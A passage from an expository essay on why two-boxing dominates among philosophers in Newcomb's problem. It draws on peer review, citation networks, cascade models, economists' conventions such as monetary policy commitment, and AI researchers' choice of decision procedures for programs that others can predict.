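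Editors don't choose referees at random, though. Half of the editors surveyed said they consider choosing referees whose views oppose the author's, which would send defences of causal decision theory to its critics. Referees may also be able to set their own opinions aside. One commenter on Daily Nous said he often writes in his reports that a paper needn't convince the reviewer to deserve publication.

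Lee and Schunn found that philosophers are harsh reviewers. They examined 423 reviews of papers submitted to a cognitive science conference in 2007, which had no quota for acceptances and little pressure on space. Inflammatory comments appeared in 13% of the philosophy reviews and 7% of the psychology reviews, and the organisers rejected 41% of the philosophy papers and 20% of the psychology papers. Harshness could make it harder to publish anything, but it doesn't help a majority view unless referees are harsher towards the minority, which Lee and Schunn did not test.

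The best-known charge of editorial bias in philosophy is that journals favour some ways of doing the subject over others. Katzav and Vaesen (2017), in *Pluralism and Peer Review in Philosophy*, examined *Mind* under G. E. Moore, who changed its policy around 1924 to favour some approaches over others that were still thriving in Britain. They think today's leading journals are partisan too, because these journals demand a kind of rigour and clarity that only mainstream analytic philosophers recognise. A reader responding to Daily Nous' *Quality Control, Methodological Bias, and Persistent Disagreement in Philosophy* asked whether Moore was prejudiced or had just received many obscure and badly argued papers. The same question arises about any rejection, and we can't answer it without reading the rejected papers.

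Partisanship of that kind could hardly have helped Lewis against Jeffrey, because causal and evidential theorists write in the same style, use the same mathematics and argue about the same examples. It would be more of an obstacle for someone from another field with a different vocabulary.

### The rewards of dissent

Referees look for novelty as well as soundness. *The Questions a Referee Should Ask* recommends asking how likely a paper is to change the mind of a well-informed, undecided reader, and whether it could reshape the debate. A tenth defence of two-boxing would do badly on both questions, while a short thought experiment in which causal decision theory seems to give terrible advice would do well. Such a case is more interesting the more people accept the theory.

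Counterexamples also give the theory's defenders something to write about. After Egan published his would-be assassin and similar cases in 2007, Joyce replied in *Regret and instability in causal decision theory* that the theory handles them "exactly right" and that Egan had misapplied it. In *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?* (2007), Joyce returned to Jeffrey's ratifiability defence, which Jeffrey himself had come to doubt. Joyce found the doubts unconvincing but held that the defence works only if we tacitly assume the causal theory. Critics and defenders both get publications from exchanges like these, and both would lose out if the dispute were settled.

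If philosophers benefit professionally from dissent, critics of causal decision theory should appear in good journals more often than their numbers in the profession would suggest. Weatherson's *A History of Philosophy Journals Using Topic Modeling* provides a rough check. It applies a topic model to the text of more than 32,000 journal articles published between 1876 and 2013. The model groups words that tend to occur together, such as "box", "choice" and "utility", and estimates how far each article belongs to each group.

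*6.26 Decision Theory* describes a group of 22 articles whose keywords include "choose", "box" and "causal". Weatherson lists ten characteristic ones. Ahmed wrote three, and Price and Egan wrote one each, so half are by people who have attacked the causal theory or defended evidential reasoning. None of the ten has a title that indicates a defence of the causal theory. Egan's and Price's papers both appeared in *The Philosophical Review*, one of the hardest journals to get into, as did a paper by Rachael Briggs that treats the paradoxes of decision theory as voting paradoxes. Two of Ahmed's papers are short, at eight and ten pages, as we would expect if brief challenges to a known theory are a good way to get published.

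By comparison, fewer than a quarter of the specialists who took a side in 2020 were one-boxers. The comparison is loose, because Egan rejects the evidential theory, one of the ten articles is about the philosophy of language, and "characteristic" only means that an article's vocabulary fits the group well. Still, the list suggests that journals readily publish critics, as long as the critics write about the causal theory in terms its supporters understand. It is hard to reconcile with the idea that journals shut critics out.

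We don't know how many other critics tried and failed to publish, because rejected papers leave no public record, and an author who can publish three attacks on a theory may just be unusually good. A fair test would submit two versions of the same paper, under the same name, with opposite conclusions. They would be fairly easy to write, because Nozick's two tables already supply matching arguments for each side. Lee and Schunn describe a similar experiment in psychology that changed the names instead. Douglas Peters and Stephen Ceci resubmitted published papers to the journals that had printed them, under invented names from obscure institutions. The journals rejected nearly 90% of them, often for "serious methodological flaws".

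### Teachers and textbooks

At least one later leader of causal decision theory, James Joyce, studied under one of its founders, Gibbard. According to the Mathematics Genealogy Project's *James Michael Joyce*, Joyce received his doctorate from the University of Michigan in 1991, with Gibbard and Lawrence Sklar as his advisers.

Gibbard may have persuaded Joyce, Joyce may have deferred to him, or Joyce may have wanted to work with Gibbard because he already found the theory attractive. Neither the surveys nor a single pair of names can show which explanation is right. Joyce didn't defer on everything, since he later judged Gibbard's foundation for the theory to be less than ideal. Joyce's own influence as a supervisor looks modest. The project lists three students, all at Michigan, and five academic descendants in total, though its records may be incomplete. Even if all five had been among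 the 35 or so specialists who chose two boxes in 2020, they would have made up only about a seventh of the group.

The views of one-boxers' students would be a better test of deference, but the PhilPapers data that Bourget and Chalmers published don't record who supervised whom.

Textbooks reach more people than supervisors do. Titelbaum's chapter presents Jeffrey's theory before the causal one. This follows the order in which philosophers discovered them, and it is easier to teach because the causal formula is more complicated. But it also leaves students with the impression that the causal theory is the final one, unless the book goes on to Egan's proposed counterexamples to it.

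Collections of readings can have a similar effect. The 2016 sourcebook *Readings in Formal Epistemology* includes a 35-page chapter by Joyce, "Causal decision theory". It opens with a Prisoner's Dilemma in which your opponent is your twin, who will probably do whatever you do. Joyce grants that readers who find the answer easy may disagree about what it is, then presents the dominance argument as "a standard line". The introduction is fair, but students who first meet the case here immediately learn which answer is standard.

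Nobody seems to have checked how many textbooks present the theories in this order, how many pages they give to each, or whether their readers' opinions change.

### The prestige of David Lewis

Philosophers plausibly defer to Lewis, since they cite him more than almost anyone else. Daily Nous' *The 378 Most-Cited Contemporary Authors in the SEP* ranks authors by how often the Stanford Encyclopedia cites them. Lewis comes first with a score of 307, ahead of W. V. O. Quine with 213. In *The 253 Most Cited Works in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, Schwitzgebel considers citations in the encyclopedia a better measure of influence in mainstream English-language philosophy than the usual citation databases.

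In *A Co-Citation Network for Philosophy* (2013), the sociologist Healy took about 2,200 articles from two decades of four leading journals and linked any two works that the same article cited. The more often two works are cited together, the more likely they are to belong to the same conversation. He kept the roughly 520 works with at least ten citations and used a program to sort them into communities. Lewis's book *On the Plurality of Worlds* was one of the two most important works in the network, and one of his papers was central to the community on knowledge.

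Healy named communities on metaphysics, ethics, free will and several other subjects, but none on decision theory. He found one on conditionals and causation, and Lewis may influence people who never study Newcomb's problem through that literature. A student of metaphysics or the philosophy of language learns to evaluate "if I had done otherwise" by holding the past fixed. If she is later asked about Newcomb's problem, she can reach the causal answer by a method she already uses. Her training would then favor two-boxing even without a course in decision theory, which might explain why two-boxing is more common in the more analytic departments. We could test this by asking students about Newcomb's problem before and after a course on conditionals.

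Philosophers can cite Lewis without agreeing with him. *On the Plurality of Worlds* argues that other possible worlds are as real as ours. Philosophers have discussed this view for decades and very few have accepted it, so Lewis's prestige alone is not enough to persuade them. His prestige probably matters more when they already find a view tempting, but then we also need to explain why they find it tempting. The 384 citations that PhilArchive shows for Joyce's 1999 book don't measure agreement either, because critics of causal decision theory also have a reason to cite it.

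None of these studies isolates the dispute. In Weatherson's main model, *2.57 Decision Theory* covers 235 articles, or 0.7% of the total, but its keywords include "Mill" and "utilitarianism", and he placed it under ethics. He found less decision theory there than he expected, and thinks the model assigned some of the missing work to *2.84 Formal Epistemology* (the mathematical study of belief), which has 375 articles and includes "Jeffrey" among its keywords. Decision theory is, on these figures, a small field whose members must often referee and cite each other, but the figures don't measure how many articles support each side or whether the balance has changed.

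### Information cascades

People can also come to agree without pressure or rewards, by treating each other's opinions as evidence. In 1992 the economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch showed that this can lead a whole group of sensible people to the wrong answer. They called the process an informational cascade.

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and each person has an independent private judgement about it that is right 60% of the time. People announce their answers one at a time, and everyone hears the earlier answers but not the judgements behind them. Each person gives the answer that is more probable given everything she knows, and follows her own judgement if the evidence is balanced.

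The first person announces her own judgement. If the second person's judgement differs, the evidence is balanced, so he announces his own, and the third person is back where the first one started. But suppose the first two both say "two boxes" and the third privately favours one. She has two judgements against her own, so she says "two boxes" as well. Because she would have said this whatever she privately thought, the fourth person learns nothing from her answer. He is in the same position she was, so he also says "two boxes", as does everyone after him.

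To find how often the group goes wrong, take people in pairs until a pair agrees. Both members are right with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, and both are wrong with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. Otherwise they disagree and the process starts again. So the probability that the first pair to agree is wrong is:

0.16 ÷ (0.36 + 0.16) ≈ 0.31

A cascade nearly always begins early. The chance that ten people answer without starting one is 0.48⁵, or about 2.5%. If 45 people instead secretly wrote down their judgements, the majority would be wrong only about 9% of the time. An outsider who meets a hundred people in a cascade should therefore give their agreement no more weight than that of two people who agreed independently.

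The people in the model copy because it is reasonable given the information each of them has, not because they are timid or dishonest. Philosophers who trust a famous name may be reasonable in a similar way. Levy argues in *Philosophy, Bullshit, and Peer Review* that knowing who wrote a paper or where it appeared can properly affect how good its arguments seem to us.

The model has problems as an account of the specialists' majority. A cascade ends in unanimity, but more than a fifth of the specialists who take a side still choose one box after half a century. People with the weakest opinions of their own should also be the most ready to copy others, so philosophers who don't specialise in decision theory should agree with one another more than specialists do. But they are nearly evenly divided, perhaps because many of them don't know what the specialists think.

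Philosophers also publish their reasons, which makes cascades fragile. In a cascade, the thousandth person to say "two boxes" is still relying on two private judgements. If someone publishes a contrary private judgement, the margin in favour of two boxes falls to one. The next person who privately favours one box then has balanced evidence and will say so. Critics such as Price, Ahmed and Horgan have been publishing contrary judgements, with arguments, since 1981.

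Many small cascades would fit better than one large one. Suppose students in each graduate seminar give their answers in turn, and the seminar settles on the answer of the first pair to agree. If 60% of students initially lean towards two boxes, 69% of seminars will favour two boxes, whichever answer is right. This is close to the 2009 survey results, in which 60% of faculty who took a side were two-boxers, as were 70% of specialists. The 2020 results fit less well. The same calculation predicts 58% if students start out like non-specialists in general, or 70% if they start out like philosophers in leading departments, but the actual figure for specialists was 77%. Small cascades would also make people from the same seminar tend to agree with each other, but we have no data on whether they do.

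The cascade model applies to LessWrong at least as well as to academic philosophy. Newcomers can see the site's answer before working out their own, and its nine-to-one majority is closer to the unanimity a cascade should produce, but people there also publish their reasons.

### Communities that share evidence

Philosophers of science have built models in which people keep learning after they have formed an opinion. Zollman, who co-wrote the argument about rejection rates, published some of the best known in 2007 and 2010. In his models, scientists choose between an old method with a known success rate and a new one that may be slightly better or worse. Using the old method teaches them nothing about the new one. In each round, every scientist uses the method she currently thinks is better, shares the results with the colleagues she is in contact with, and revises her opinion in light of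 their results.

If everyone is in contact with everyone else, an unlucky run of early results can lead the whole community to give up a new method that is better than the old one. Nobody then tries it again, so nobody discovers the mistake. With fewer contacts, those results spread more slowly, and some people go on using the new method long enough to show that it works. Zollman found that sparsely connected groups took longer to agree but were more often right. Sarah Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor showed in 2017 that this advantage appears only when the problem is difficult, for example when the two methods are nearly equally good.

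Causal and evidential decision theorists already agree about how much one-boxers and two-boxers win in Newcomb's problem, so they would learn nothing new from watching a million people play. The scientists in Zollman's model disagree about how often a method works, and they would agree if they could see enough trials. This difference weakens one explanation of decision theory's history, which is that a small field whose members all read each other turned against the evidential theory around 1980, and too few people worked on it afterwards to find out what it could do.

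We might treat verdicts about imaginary cases as decision theory's results, but unlike thermometer readings, they sometimes depend on which theory a person holds. Most philosophers who considered the smoking gene case counted it against Jeffrey's formula, and many counted Egan's assassin case against the causal formula. The verdict on Egan's case depended on theory when causal theorists asked readers to reconsider it.

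In 2018, O'Connor and James Weatherall published a model closer to the actual dispute, in which scientists give less weight to evidence from people whose opinions are far from their own. Such a community can split into two camps that never agree, even though good evidence keeps coming in.

Rainer Hegselmann and Ulrich Krause showed in 2002 that lasting camps can form even when no one receives any evidence. Each person in their model holds an opinion between 0 and 1, which we can read as her confidence that two-boxing is right. In each round she moves to the average of her own opinion and all others within a certain distance of it. Suppose six people start at 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. If they listen to anyone within 0.25, they split after one round into three people at 0.2 and three at 0.8, and stay there. If they listen to anyone within 0.45, all six reach 0.5 after four rounds.

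This model suits the subject best because it is the only one of these models that needs neither an agreed observation nor an eventual consensus. However, it would produce the same two camps whether two-boxing was right or wrong, and the people in it respond only to opinions, never to arguments. It also makes everyone in a camp think alike. Its assumption that people stop listening to distant opinions doesn't fit specialists on different sides, who clearly do listen, since they referee, cite and answer each other. It is easier to imagine university philosophers and those outside ignoring each other, because they have different journals, different teachers and often different reasons for wanting a decision theory.

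## Economics and the conventions that set Newcomb's problem aside

Economists use decision theory constantly, but few have joined the dispute over Newcomb's problem. Their standard methods usually give the causal answer, because two conventions settle in advance what a chooser should hold fixed. Both conventions are older than Nozick's essay, so economists can't have taken them from causal decision theorists.

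### States that acts leave alone

Leonard Savage published the first convention in 1954, as part of the theory of choice that economists still teach. In Savage's theory you attach probabilities to states of the world, and an act assigns an outcome to each state. You then value the act like this:

U(A) = Σ P(S) × u(A, S)

Savage's formula for expected utility uses P(S), the probability of a state, where Jeffrey's uses P(S | A), the probability of the state given the act. Someone using Savage's formula to decide whether to carry an umbrella uses the same probability of rain for both options. If the states in Newcomb's problem are "the opaque box is full" and "the opaque box is empty", Savage's formula favours two-boxing by $1,000, as Lewis's does.

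But the formula doesn't specify which states to use. Suppose the states are "the predictor is right", with a probability of 99%, and "the predictor is wrong", with a probability of 1%. These probabilities are also the same for both acts, and Savage's formula now gives $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for two, which are Jeffrey's figures. Which states to use depends on whether "independent" of an act means that the act can't influence the state or that the act is no evidence about it. For the weather, and most other things economists model, the two meanings pick out the same states, so an economist can use Savage's theory for a whole career without choosing between them.

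*The Resistible Rise of Bayesian Thinking in Management* (Cabantous and Gond, 2015) uses archives and 32 interviews to trace how Bayesian decision theory entered management research in the 1950s and 1960s. Its promoters faced opposition from statisticians who rejected subjective probabilities, and they also had to show practitioners that such abstract principles were useful. Nobody had yet published Newcomb's problem, so those who came to accept Savage's theory had no reason to ask which kind of independence they were accepting.

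Savage's theory may also have made it easier for causal decision theory to gain acceptance. Jeffrey's theory was established earlier among philosophers, but Savage's was older and had the support of economics, a much larger discipline. Philosophers who abandoned Jeffrey's theory in the 1970s could use tools that economists already trusted, and Joyce later noted that many causal theorists had relied on Savage's framework. The founders of causal decision theory, however, argued from cases like the smoking gene rather than from the authority of economics.

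### Playing against a copy

The second convention comes from game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which nobody could do better by changing her own strategy while the others kept theirs. To find one, you take the other players' strategies as given.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this method recommends defection. Frank, Gilovich and Regan (1993), in *Does Studying Economics Inhibit Cooperation?*, had students play for these amounts:

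| Your payoff | The other player cooperates | The other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | $2 | $0 |
| You defect | $3 | $1 |

If the other player cooperates with probability p, you can expect 2p dollars from cooperating and 3p + (1 − p) = 2p + 1 dollars from defecting. Defecting is better by a dollar whatever p is, so the only equilibrium is for both players to defect.

Now suppose the other player is an exact copy of you, in an identical room, who will almost certainly do whatever you do. The calculation is the same, because your choice still can't change p. You and your copy both defect and get $1 each, when you could have had $2 each.

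Lewis, in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argued that the Prisoners' Dilemma and Newcomb's problem are the same problem in different settings. In the table, the other player's cooperation adds $2 to your payoff, like the million in Newcomb's problem, and your defecting always adds $1, like the visible thousand. An evidential theorist asks how likely the other player is to match her choice. If that probability is m, she expects 2m from cooperating and m + 3(1 − m), or 3 − 2m, from defecting. She therefore cooperates when m is above 75%, as it is with a copy of herself but not with most strangers.

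*Dependency Equilibria*, a manuscript submitted to *Theoretical Economics*, challenges the convention. It grants that the players in such a game can't influence each other, but says that the usual next step, treating their choices as statistically unrelated, is generally a fallacy. Two people can choose alike because something in their past made them alike, as with the copies. The objection is sound, but a causal theorist can accept it and still defect. She agrees that her copy will probably do as she does, but denies that this is a reason to cooperate.

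Evidential theorists can use equilibrium reasoning too. In *Isolation, Assurance and Rules*, the economist Peter Hammond (2008) says that Hyun Song Shin showed how to express Jeffrey's idea of ratifiability in terms familiar to game theorists. Only defection is ratifiable against your copy, because if you had decided to cooperate, you would expect $2 and could get $3 by defecting. An economist who defects for this reason agrees with Jeffrey's revised evidential theory as much as with Lewis's causal one.

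### Inflation as a Newcomb problem

Economists do study cases where people suffer for being predictable. The best-known treatment is Kydland and Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). One of its examples is a government that doesn't want anyone to build houses on a flood plain, but would pay for dams to protect any houses already there. People foresee this, so they build, and the government pays for the dams. The government does the best thing available at each stage, yet ends up with the houses it wanted to prevent.

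Kydland and Prescott's main example is monetary policy. Firms and workers agree on prices and wages in the light of the inflation they expect. If inflation turns out higher than that, unemployment falls for a while, and if it turns out lower, unemployment rises. In their model:

unemployment = natural rate + λ × (expected inflation − actual inflation)

The natural rate is the level of unemployment when people have forecast inflation correctly, and λ measures how strongly unexpected inflation affects unemployment. Macmillan's *Time Inconsistency and the Tradeoff Between Inflation and Unemployment*, a textbook appendix, presents the same relationship.

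To see how the problem arises, suppose that the natural rate is 5% and that each point of unexpected inflation lowers unemployment by half a point. Suppose also that society's loss is the unemployment rate plus one-sixteenth of the square of the inflation rate, so that 4% inflation costs as much as one point of unemployment. These numbers are invented. If a central banker must choose between 0% and 4%, the losses are:

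| Society's loss | The public expected 0% | The public expected 4% |
|---|---|---|
| The central banker chooses 0% | 5 | 7 |
| The central banker chooses 4% | 4 | 6 |

The public has already formed its expectations when she decides. Choosing 4% reduces the loss by one point in either column. It would also be her best choice if she could pick any rate, because at 4% the harm from one more point of inflation exactly offsets the benefit of the extra half point of employment it brings. But the public understands her position as well as she does and expects 4%. Society ends up with a loss of 6, because the 4% inflation leaves unemployment at 5%. If everyone had expected 0% and she had chosen it, the loss would have been 5.

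The economists Roman Frydman, Gerald O'Driscoll and Andrew Schotter compared this predicament with Newcomb's problem in 1982. Broome (1989), in *An economic Newcomb problem*, called the theory of rational expectations "a perfect example of a practical Newcomb problem". Rational expectations means, roughly, that people's forecasts aren't systematically wrong. The public is the predictor, and the four outcomes rank in the same order as Newcomb's. Surprise inflation is best, like getting both the million and the thousand. Stable prices that everyone expected come second, like getting the million alone. Expected inflation is third, like the two-boxer's $1,000, and an unexpected monetary squeeze is worst, like the empty box.

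The match is imperfect if the central banker can find out what the public expects from surveys, bond prices and signed wage agreements. Once she knows the forecast, her position is like Newcomb's problem with both boxes transparent, and an evidential theorist would choose 4%, as a causal theorist would. The two theorists disagree only if they have to act without knowing the forecast. The evidential theorist then chooses 0% if she thinks the public is more than 75% likely to have foreseen her choice. The threshold is the same as in the Prisoner's Dilemma because the losses of 4, 5, 6 and 7 are spaced like the payoffs of $3, $2, $1 and $0.

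### Commitment as the remedy

Kydland and Prescott proposed taking the choice away from the central banker rather than asking her to reason differently. They wrote that it is "hard to fault" a policymaker who acts as she does, and they denied that she is short-sighted, since she takes account of how her decision affects the future. But nothing makes later policymakers consider how their predictable choices affect what people expect today. If a rule compelled the central banker to keep prices stable, people would expect stable prices, and unemployment would be no higher than before.

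Causal decision theory recommends this remedy because a rule that people know about beforehand causes them to expect low inflation, and the causal formula counts that benefit. As Schwarz said, hardly anyone disputes that you should bind yourself before the predictor arrives if you can. The disagreement is about what someone should do when no rule binds her and the prediction has already been made. Economists would generally expect her to inflate, and would spend their time designing a better rule.

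A good reputation can replace a rule if the same decision comes up every year. Suppose that one burst of inflation would lead the public to expect 4% ever after. The central banker would gain one point this year by surprising people and lose one point in each later year, so she should keep inflation at zero unless she cares very little about the future. This reason is causal too, because inflating now would cause the later losses. But if the public expects 4% whatever she does, she has no reputation to protect and might as well inflate. Repeated decisions can therefore support more than one equilibrium. *Expectations, Credibility, and Time-Consistent Monetary Policy* (Ireland 1998) traces that difficulty to the assumption of rational expectations and proposes other assumptions under which a central bank can build credibility.

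*The Hangman's Paradox and Newcomb's Paradox as Psychological Games* applies the same approach to the original boxes and attributes the chooser's misfortune to his having an extra option. If he could take only the opaque box, the predictor would foresee this and fill it. The right to take the thousand as well changes the prediction and costs him nearly a million, although using that right is always the better choice. A philosopher who one-boxes would say that he should decline to use the right, whereas an economist would tell him to give it up before the predictor makes the prediction.

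This way of thinking has been very successful in economics. *Modern Macroeconomics in Practice*, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, lists Kydland and Prescott's argument among three developments behind modern policy analysis. Economists may feel little need for another theory of choice partly because they have a remedy that works. Governments can usually pass laws before the public forms its expectations, but the person in Newcomb's problem always arrives after the prediction has been made.

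### Evidential reasoning as a bias

Economists have to explain why some people cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. One explanation is that these people care about the other player or about fairness. Another is that they reason as evidential decision theorists would. *Magical thinking* (Daley and Sadowski, 2017) states this second idea mathematically.

In their model, each player has a degree of magical thinking, α, between 0 and 1. She acts as if there were a probability α that her opponent will do whatever she does, and a probability 1 − α that the opponent will choose independently. Let P be her probability that an independent opponent defects. With Frank and colleagues' payoffs, her two options are worth:

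V(cooperate) = α × 2 + (1 − α) × 2(1 − P)

V(defect) = α × 1 + (1 − α) × (3 − 2P)

Cooperating beats defecting by 2α − 1, so she cooperates when α is more than a half. A player whose α is 0 is the ordinary player of game theory, who always defects. Someone who reasons evidentially and faces an exact copy of herself would set α at 1.

Daley and Sadowski proved a representation theorem for their model, showing that if a group's choices across many Prisoner's Dilemmas meet certain conditions, its members act as if each had a fixed α. One condition is that a player willing to defect in one game doesn't prefer to cooperate in another where defection pays more. The model also accounts for Shafir and Tversky's finding that players cooperate less once they know what the other has done. The theorem requires only that choices be orderly and predictable, and the choices of magical thinkers can be both.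 Joyce had wanted a theorem of this kind to make causal decision theory respectable, but this one describes conduct that Daley and Sadowski regard as a mistake.

Daley and Sadowski acknowledge that evidential theorists recommend the same behaviour and that intelligent, serious people have reasoned this way. They decline to join the philosophical debate, but say that the kind of data they study presupposes that magical thinking is a "cognitive error".

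The label is fair for the experiments they have in mind, where the opponents are anonymous strangers. Suppose an evidential theorist has no idea how often people cooperate, thinks every rate from 0% to 100% equally likely, and treats her own choice as one observation. If she cooperates, her probability that a stranger will do the same rises from one-half to two-thirds. She needs 75% with these payoffs, so she should defect, like the causal theorist. Anyone who cooperates for money in this situation either has better grounds for expecting a match or is overestimating how much strangers resemble her. But the argument doesn't apply to a copy or to a predictor with a long record of success. In those cases the expectation of a match is correct, and the theories disagree about whether to act on it.

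Hammond is kinder to evidential reasoning, though he calls it "rational folly". He imagines a large population in which everyone would be better off if all cooperated, but each person gains by defecting. To use invented figures, say that each person who cooperates gives up 4 units, and that everyone receives 10 units times the share of people who cooperate. People who believe that others like them will cooperate only if they do will then cooperate as long as they make up more than 40% of the population, because each of them will receive more than the 4 units they give up. Hammond wants more of this folly, because it would make people better off. He calls two-boxing obviously dominant in Newcomb's problem, but he is also drawn to one-boxing. He recasts the problem, with the same possible payoffs, as a choice of whether to bet the $1,000 on the opaque box, which the predictor has filled only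 if it foresaw the bet. He says that the bet seems "quite tempting", except to someone who urgently needs the $1,000. He also thinks it is rational for two identical computer programs to cooperate if they can check each other's code.

### Does studying economics make people defect?

If a discipline teaches defection for decades, its students might learn to defect. Research on this question is useful here because it has used better methods than the surveys of philosophers to separate the effects of training from those of selection.

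In 267 games played by Frank and colleagues' students, economics majors defected 60.4% of the time and other students 38.8%. Men defected more than women and are more likely to study economics, but after an adjustment for sex, age and the conditions of play, economics majors were still about 17 percentage points more likely to defect. The gap nearly vanished when players had a few minutes to talk and could promise each other to cooperate. Although nobody could enforce the promises, economics majors then defected 28.6% of the time and other students 25.9%.

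Those figures alone don't show that the courses were responsible. Frank and colleagues also compared younger students with older ones in the games without promises. Among non-economists, defection fell from 53.7% in the first two years to 40.2% in the last two. Among economics majors it hardly changed, from 73.7% to 70.0%. This could mean that economics courses hold back a normal growth in cooperation, but the economics majors were already far less cooperative in their first two years. In a separate survey at the beginning and end of a term, students in two introductory economics classes answered questions about honesty, such as whether they would return a lost envelope of cash. The class whose teacher stressed the Prisoner's Dilemma moved further towards dishonest answers than the other class, and both moved further than an astronomy class. Frank and colleagues admitted that they had weaker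 evidence that training caused the difference between economists and others than that the difference existed.

Other researchers soon disagreed. Yezer, Goldfarb and Poppen (1996), in *Does Studying Economics Discourage Cooperation?*, urged people to look at what economists do in real life rather than how they answer questions or play games. According to Frey and Meier (2003), Yezer and colleagues even claimed that economists are more cooperative than others, while John Carter and Michael Irons had concluded from an earlier experiment that economists are "born, not made". Frey and Meier's own study of students' charitable donations also favoured selection over training as the explanation.

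More recent studies have mostly supported them. Girardi, Mamunuru and colleagues (2024), in *Does studying economics make you selfish?*, estimated the effect of four intermediate economics courses by comparing how much students on a course changed with how much similar students changed without it (a difference-in-differences method). They found no discernible effect on self-interest, or on how selfish students thought other people were. Petersen, Sonnabend and Weibler (2025), in *Do Fields of Study Shape Social Preferences?*, describe a Chinese study by Chen and colleagues that used cut-offs in university admissions, where chance largely decides who gets into which subject. It also found no difference between economics students and others.

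Petersen and colleagues found evidence of both selection and training. They used a 2010 experiment in which 218 business and social work students divided money between themselves and a stranger. First-term business students gave away less than social work students, and final-term business students gave the least. Petersen and colleagues attribute roughly half of the gap in completely selfish choices to training. However, their first-term and final-term students were different people, so the two groups may have differed from the start. Studies that follow the same students over time, or rely on near-random admission, have found less evidence that training has an effect.

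These studies also measure selfishness, which is different from causal reasoning. A causal theorist who cares about her opponent may cooperate, and a completely selfish evidential theorist will cooperate with her copy. The two theories can't disagree about how to divide money with a stranger who has no decision to make. Frank and colleagues came closest to separating selfishness from causal reasoning when they asked students what they would do if they knew their partner would cooperate. Fifty-eight percent of the economics students said they would defect, compared with 34% of the others. Neither theory gives a selfish player any reason to cooperate once she knows her partner's choice, so most of the non-economists must have been thinking about something besides the money, such as fairness. The results provide no evidence that economics courses turn one-boxers into two-boxers, and very little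 evidence that they don't.

### Whether a convention is an opinion

Nobody seems to have published a survey of economists' answers to Newcomb's problem, so the best evidence of their opinion is how they build models. Economists calculate as causal decision theory recommends, and some call the alternative an error, so someone counting the theory's supporters might want to include them all.

Much of this is weaker evidence of support for causal decision theory than it seems. Economists can use Savage's theory and equilibrium reasoning without rejecting evidential decision theory, because these tools are simple and work well where the two decision theories agree, which covers nearly everything economists study. Many economists also use them to predict what people will do, without taking a view on what people ought to do. Even economists' treatment of the Prisoner's Dilemma fits ratifiability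 as well as it fits the causal theory.

The monetary example counts for more because economists there faced a case with nearly the structure of Newcomb's problem and could see that their method led to a worse result. They kept the method and changed the institutions. This suggests that many of them would take both boxes if asked, but because they had a workable remedy, they never had to decide what to do without one. If economists had examined the arguments on each side and then chosen two boxes, their agreement would be valuable, because Lewis and his students had little influence on them. But most of them have inherited a way of setting up problems in which the question doesn't come up.

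## AI research and the choice of a decision procedure for a program

Economists can often remove a Newcomb problem by changing the rules before anyone makes a prediction. AI researchers can also design the program that makes the choice. They settle how it will make decisions before it faces a predictor, who may then read its code, test a copy of it or study records of similar programs. They therefore want to know which decision procedure does well when people run, copy and inspect the program. Philosophers, by contrast, usually ask what someone should do when the boxes are in front of her and the predictor has gone.

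### What a designer wants to know

Suppose you must install either a one-boxing program or a two-boxing program, which a predictor with 99% accuracy will then inspect. The expected payoff is $990,000 for the one-boxer and $11,000 for the two-boxer. Your choice of program influences what goes into the opaque box, so CDT and EDT both recommend installing the one-boxer. This is Schwarz's point about binding yourself in advance, applied to software. A causal theorist can build a one-boxing machine and still think that it chooses wrongly whenever it takes only the opaque box.

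People seldom meet accurate predictors or exact copies of themselves, but a company may run thousands of copies of one program, and anyone with the code can run it to find out what it will do. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper from MIRI, treats an agent as a part of its environment that others can reason about like any other part. It describes Newcomb-like problems as those in which the world contains several "approximately you-shaped pieces".

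*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, a 2021 machine learning conference paper by Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, argues that Newcomblike problems are common wherever AI systems deal with people. For example, a developer might test a self-driving car by choosing at random each day between a careful style and an aggressive one. Other drivers don't know which style is in use, so careful driving will probably come out ahead. But once these cars are everywhere and drivers know how timid they are, people will cut in front of them, and careful driving will be slower and less safe than the test suggested.

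The car is a weaker example than Newcomb's boxes because other drivers learn from how such cars have behaved, and a causal theorist can count the damage that timid driving does to the cars' reputation. A single car can hardly change what people think of the whole fleet on any one day, but the company that picks the driving style for every car can, so it has a causal reason to care about being predictable.

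AI researchers also tend to judge a procedure by its results over many problems, while philosophers give more weight to what seems right in a single case. In reinforcement learning, a program learns from numerical rewards, and the optimal policy, or rule for choosing actions, is by definition the one with the highest expected reward. *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (2021) applies this standard to environments that contain a copy of the learner. One environment uses the copy to work out, at each step, how the learner would be acting if all its rewards so far had been zero. The paper reports that in environments like these the optimal strategy for Newcomb's problem "becomes clear", and that it is to take one box.

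Reinforcement learning scores whole policies by the reward they earn, which is the same standard behind the taunt that Lewis answered, "Why ain'cha rich?" A student of reinforcement learning could therefore learn to favor one-boxing without hearing any argument for it, as a student of economics learns the opposite habit from equilibrium reasoning.

Scoring by results also leaves open which environments to count. Take Schwarz's vengeful demon, who enriches only those who would take both boxes in the original problem. If a program meets Newcomb's predictor with probability f and the demon otherwise, and neither makes mistakes, the two policies are worth:

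one-boxing policy: f × $1,000,000 + (1 − f) × $1,000

two-boxing policy: f × $1,000 + (1 − f) × $1,001,000

The one-boxing policy is better only if f is above about 50.03%. A designer may have good reason to think f is that high, since people prefer to deal with programs they can trust, but that reason depends on facts about her customers. She must also decide whether to care about the average result or the worst one. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) uses the worst case, and argues that both CDT and EDT misrepresent the causal structure of Newcomb's problem.

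### Acts as interventions

The do-operator, a standard tool in AI research and statistics, favours two-boxing. The computer scientist Judea Pearl devised it to separate the effects of doing something from what we learn by seeing it done. To find P(S | do(A)), the probability of S if you make A happen, you draw a graph with arrows from causes to effects, delete every arrow that leads into A, fix A, and calculate the probability of S.

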